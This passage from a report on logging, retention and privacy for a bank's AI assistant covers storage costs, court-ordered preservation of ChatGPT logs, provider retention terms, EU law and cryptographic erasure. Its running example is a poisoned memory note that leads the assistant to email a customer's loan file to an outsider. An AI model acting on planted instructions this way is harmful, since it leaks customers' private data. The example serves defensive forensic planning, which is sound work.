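There would therefore be a 99% chance that the bank had no record of the day 40 email. Sampling works better for detecting large campaigns. A 1% sample of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to distillation would contain about 160,000 of them. But even when a sample reveals an attack, the operator can't use it to list everyone affected.

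Sampling individual events is worse than sampling whole sessions because it breaks the links between events. If the bank kept each event with a 1% chance, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of keeping all three tool calls from day 40.

An operator can instead keep every session that meets a rule, such as every session in which the assistant sends an email outside the bank. That rule would have saved the trace from day 40, but not the session from day 12 in the poisoned-memory example, in which the assistant only read a letter and wrote a note.

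### Tiered storage and hashes

Tiered storage keeps recent records on fast, searchable systems and moves older ones to cheaper storage. Errico and colleagues recommend it for agent logs, and also recommend keeping a summary of each session or incident instead of every low-level event, but they give no measurements. Archiving a record doesn't destroy any of it, but retrieval from Deep Archive can take up to two days, which is too slow while an intruder is still active. Keeping only summaries does lose evidence, because an investigator can't replay a conversation from a summary or search it for an address it leaves out.

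Operators also have to decide when to delete records. Ying and colleagues cite an industry report in which intrusions went undetected for more than 188 days on average. An operator that deleted records after 90 days would no longer have the ones showing how such an intruder got in.

Hashes take up the least space. In Koisser and Sadeghi's system, the log notary stores about 8 KB per device per hour, or about 70 MB a year, however many entries the device logs. This is enough to locate an alteration to within a second. But nobody can recover a log entry from its hash. If the bank had kept only hashes of the retrieved passages, it couldn't have searched the passages for the outsider's address.

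### What the bank would keep

If the bank's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and each adds 10,000 tokens of new text, at 4 bytes a token the records grow by 0.8 GB a day, or 292 GB a year. Storing a year's text in S3 Standard costs about $7 a month, so the bank has no financial reason to record only a sample of its conversations.

If three servers each produced operating-system logs at the rate in Ying and colleagues' datasets, the bank would collect about 420 GB of logs a day, over 500 times as much data as from the conversations. Storing a year of raw logs would cost about $3,400 a month. Subject to the legal limits on how long it must or may keep personal data, the bank could divide its records as follows.

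| Record | Form | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, with every passage, prompt revision and tool description stored once | Full | One year |
| Login records, approvals and mail delivery logs | Full | One year |
| Training conversations, their order, and the weights of all checkpoints and served copies | Full | While any later version is in use |
| Operating-system and network logs | Full | 30 days |
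| The same logs after 30 days | Summary: a graph that includes command arguments | One year |
| Conversations more than a year old | Summary: time, account, versions, tool calls, recipients, approvals | As long as the law allows |
| Optimiser states from finished fine-tuning runs | Hash | While any later version is in use |
| Roots of the tamper-evident logs | Hash | Permanently |

The bank can discard the optimiser states because its fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat from the beginning. One copy of everything else would cost roughly $500 a month, mostly for the operating-system logs. If the bank needs to save money, it should shorten the 30-day retention period before cutting anything from the conversations, since deleting every conversation would save only about $7.

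## The cost to privacy, and the law on keeping and deleting records

Storing a year of the assistant's conversations costs the bank almost nothing, but the people in those conversations might want them deleted much sooner. At 20,000 conversations a day, a year's log contains 7.3 million, and a thief who got into it could take them all at once.

### What the logs expose

The assistant read the customer's loan file, so the trace from day 40 contains a copy of it. A file like that may list income and debts, and name a joint borrower and an adviser who have never used the assistant. Staff need permission to open the original, but engineers who repair the assistant may be able to read the copy without that permission.

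Customers also tell chatbots things they would not be asked for on a form, such as the illness behind a missed payment. Employees paste in contracts and source code. Agents add passwords and access keys from the data they can read, and a thief can use a working password from a log as easily as one from the original file. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may expose such secrets while fixing a fault, or pass on personal data without recognising the legal consequences.

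Chat logs have already leaked through ordinary mistakes. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that a software bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Errico and colleagues also mention that a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of work-planning software, exposed data to other customers.

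### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can also order an operator to keep logs and hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI models. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs "indefinitely", including deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The New York Times had suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete their history afterwards, according to Futurism. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections and suggested that its user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. Until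 then, OpenAI still stored conversations after users had deleted them from their own view.

A second dispute concerned which logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Lee writes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) that the news organisations asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. He describes the 20 million as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion, but he also writes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

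In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample by keyword and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, reasoning that the other conversations could also help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. A sample selected by keyword can't show how common something is, which was also the problem with the first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR.

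Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduced sample, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a court order that protects the material. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped. That argument doesn't apply to people like the joint borrower, whose details somebody else supplied.

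On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*). On 9 July, the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, and asked the court to punish it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the copyright question without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

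The bank can't promise its customers that it will delete every conversation on schedule, because a court may order it to stop.

### When engineers can't read the conversations

Limiting access to logs makes faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Nobody had attacked the system, but Anthropic's engineers still had to trace bad outputs to their cause, much as the bank does.

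The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next word.

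Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see conversations, particularly ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. Anthropic says this prevented engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults. It doesn't say how much time they lost as a result, and it puts more of the blame on quality tests that were too noisy.

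Access to the conversations might have helped less than this suggests. The compiler fault depended on factors such as batch size, and the same prompt could work once and then fail. A record of which type of server answered each request might have exposed the first fault without containing any private text. Software can look for stray Thai characters without anyone reading the conversation, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

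### How long the providers keep conversations

The bank runs its own model, so it sets its own retention period. A company that rents a model depends on the provider's terms. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. ZDR has never covered ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

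The table gives the terms for business use through an API as of November 2026.

| Service | Standard retention | Zero retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | For approved customers, including on its most advanced models | Images flagged as possible child abuse; specific customers whom OpenAI notifies in writing |
| Claude API, most models | At most 30 days | By agreement | Features that have to store data, such as batch processing |
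| Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days | For a limited time, for eligible customers' internal use of Fable | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties |

OpenAI's standard retention period comes from a clause that ConductAtlas archived. According to MPG ONE, Anthropic promises on one page to delete data from most of its models within 30 days, but says on another that the API doesn't keep conversation content by default.

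Anthropic introduced the 30-day minimum on 9 June 2026 for its most capable models, which it lists in *Covered Models*. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. This was also true of the distillation campaigns. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't use Fable 5 unless they let AWS retain data and share it with the model's provider as the provider requires. But Anthropic's page says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, so customers should ask what AWS actually shares.

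Many regulated companies found it hard to use a model on these terms. OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. However, OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to end zero retention on a given model for specific customers. It would then keep their conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody would review them unless the law required it.

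Anthropic's answer to the privacy cost, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is to let the customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software searches the data, and the customer's staff review the alerts. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. More than 100 customers contributed to the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes their input as feedback from "a self-selected group of large buyers".

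Both designs suit a bank investigating its own assistant, because the bank has the full text. They are less helpful to a provider investigating an attack across many customers, because its staff have only alerts to compare. If the attacker is a customer, the alert goes to them. Anthropic says its real-time checks and enforcement still apply to all traffic.

A customer also can't recover records that the provider never kept. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that turning on retention isn't retroactive. If the bank had rented Claude under zero retention and turned retention on after day 40, Anthropic would have no copy of the conversation.

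### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

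Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because it answers questions and forwards papers. It would become high-risk if it began to assess who should get a loan, and the bank would then have duties as both provider and deployer. Even then, Article 12 requires specific fields in the log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A log of times, model versions and errors might comply, although the bank couldn't search it for the outsider's address. ISO/IEC 24970,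 a planned international standard for logging by AI systems, is meant to supply more detail, and a draft went out for comment in 2025. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask the organisation to erase their data. It normally has a month to respond, but it may refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim.

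Suppose the customer from day 40 asks the bank on day 60 to erase everything. The bank can keep the trace from day 40 while it investigates and while a claim is possible. It would be harder to justify keeping the customer's other conversations, unless one of them could explain the email. The adviser has the same rights as the customer.

The GDPR can also be a reason to keep logs. After a breach of personal data, the bank normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it and, where possible, give the approximate number of people affected. The bank would have to search the logs of other conversations to find out whether the assistant had sent other customers' files to the same address.

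### Deleting from a log that nobody can edit

Removing an entry from a hash chain or a Merkle tree looks like tampering, so the bank has to make the entry unreadable instead.

The bank can encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key, and destroy that key when it has to erase them. The encrypted text remains, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read it. The bank must also destroy every backup of the key and delete any readable copies that investigators made.

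Separate keys make deduplication harder, since the same passage encrypted under two keys gives two different blocks. The bank could use one key for library documents and system prompts, and customers' keys for everything else. This wouldn't help the adviser much, because their details may be in the traces of 50 customers, and the bank can't destroy those customers' keys just to erase the adviser's details.

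Alternatively, the bank can keep the entry outside the log and put only a commitment in it:

C = H(r || entry)

Here r is a random 256-bit number stored with the entry. While the bank keeps both, it can prove what it logged by showing them. To delete the entry, it erases both. The log still contains C, but without r nobody can check a guess at the entry against it.

A plain hash, without r, doesn't offer this protection. If the bank's account numbers have eight digits, there are 100 million possible numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in a tenth of a second to find the match. If the hashes in FG-Trac's user log are plain, anyone with a list of the identifiers can reverse them in the same way.

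Longer entries can be guessable too. If an entry reads "emailed the loan file to" followed by one of 10,000 known advisers, someone with its hash can find the adviser in at most 10,000 guesses. Inclusion proofs in a Merkle tree create the same risk, because they give the reader the hash of a neighbouring entry. Each entry needs its own r before the bank can safely give such a proof to a customer.

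Erasure requests also give a dishonest operator an excuse to destroy records. An employee who wanted to hide the day 40 email could destroy the customer's key and claim that the customer had asked for erasure. The bank should log each deletion, with the time, the legal reason and the person who approved it, and keep the customer's request where that person can't alter it.

### Limiting what people can read

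The bank can also reduce the exposure from the records it keeps by removing sensitive text before the software writes the log. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for this purpose, which the bank could run on its own computers. It recognises eight categories of sensitive text, including names, email addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords, according to The Decoder. Operators can set it to redact more, which also removes more harmless text, or to redact less, which misses more personal data.

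On day 40, redaction would have removed the outsider's email address, which is the bank's best clue. The bank could instead replace each address with a tag calculated from the address and a secret key:

t = MAC(K, address)

The same address always gets the same tag, so if the mail delivery log contains the real address, an investigator with the key can calculate its tag and find every passage where the address appeared. But the bank can no longer replay the conversation properly, because the model would read a tag where it originally read an address.

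Passwords are a clearer case for redaction, because an investigator rarely needs the password itself. But OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence through stolen credentials found in saved files. If both companies had stored only tags made with different keys, they couldn't have matched the credentials by comparing tags.

Split keys prevent any one employee from reading the log alone. In a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret s is the starting point of a line:

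f(x) = s + ax

If s is 7 and a is 3, the security team gets f(1) = 10, the privacy officer f(2) = 13 and an outside auditor f(3) = 16. Any two of them can work out the line and recover 7, but one share alone fits every possible secret. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and remainders. The scheme delays investigators, since two of the three people have to be available. That can be harder to arrange at a weekend, when part of the attack on Hugging Face took place.

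Audited access means logging who opened which conversation. Anthropic says that by default no employee can read retained conversations, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that these reviewers can't alter or suppress the log of their access. Audited access delays an investigator very little, but it doesn't stop an authorised person from reading too much, so somebody has to check the log.

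With aggregate analysis, staff read no individual conversations. Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude, extracts general patterns, leaves out private details and reports only groups above a minimum size. It could reveal that thousands of accounts were asking for the same narrow skill. It would not reveal the single email to one outsider on day 40, which is far below any such minimum.

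| Measure | What it protects against | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | Anyone who obtains the log | The removed text, and accurate replay |
| Tags in place of names and addresses | Anyone without the key | Accurate replay, and matching with other organisations |
| Split keys | One dishonest or careless employee | Time, or everything if too many shares are lost |
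| Audited access | Unnoticed reading | Very little |
| Aggregate analysis | Staff reading conversations | Every individual case |

### Long or short retention

The best argument for long retention is that people often discover a compromise late. If the assistant saved a poisoned note on day 12 and the bank deleted conversations after 14 days, nobody could trace the day 40 email back to the letter that the note came from. Some intrusions go unnoticed for longer than the AI Act's six months. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that firewall logs of connections to AI services are frequently gone before her team arrives, and that some clients take three days to discover that they can't find a log or never stored it. Logs can also clear people of suspicion, because without the text the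 bank might suspect the contractor of poisoning the model when the cause was a document.

The best argument for short retention is that nobody can steal, misuse or subpoena a record that no longer exists. Every other protection depends on people and software working correctly for as long as the record exists. The purpose of a record can also change. In 2023, the users behind the 20 million ChatGPT conversations couldn't have known that a court would order OpenAI to give their chats to newspapers' lawyers. Most conversations never become evidence, so long retention exposes millions of people for the sake of a few investigations. Once an operator expects a lawsuit, however, the law may require it to keep logs it would otherwise delete.

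The bank could keep the full text of a conversation for a year if the assistant sent something, changed something or wrote to its memory, and for 90 days otherwise. That would preserve the conversations from day 12 and day 40. For older conversations in which somebody merely tested what the assistant would agree to, the bank would have only the times, accounts and model versions. This seems a reasonable loss, because few attacks are likely to depend on such a conversation, and keeping the text longer would leave many customers' conversations on file. The bank should encrypt the text it keeps under customers' keys, require two people to unlock those keys, and publish the retention periods with a warning that a court can extend them.
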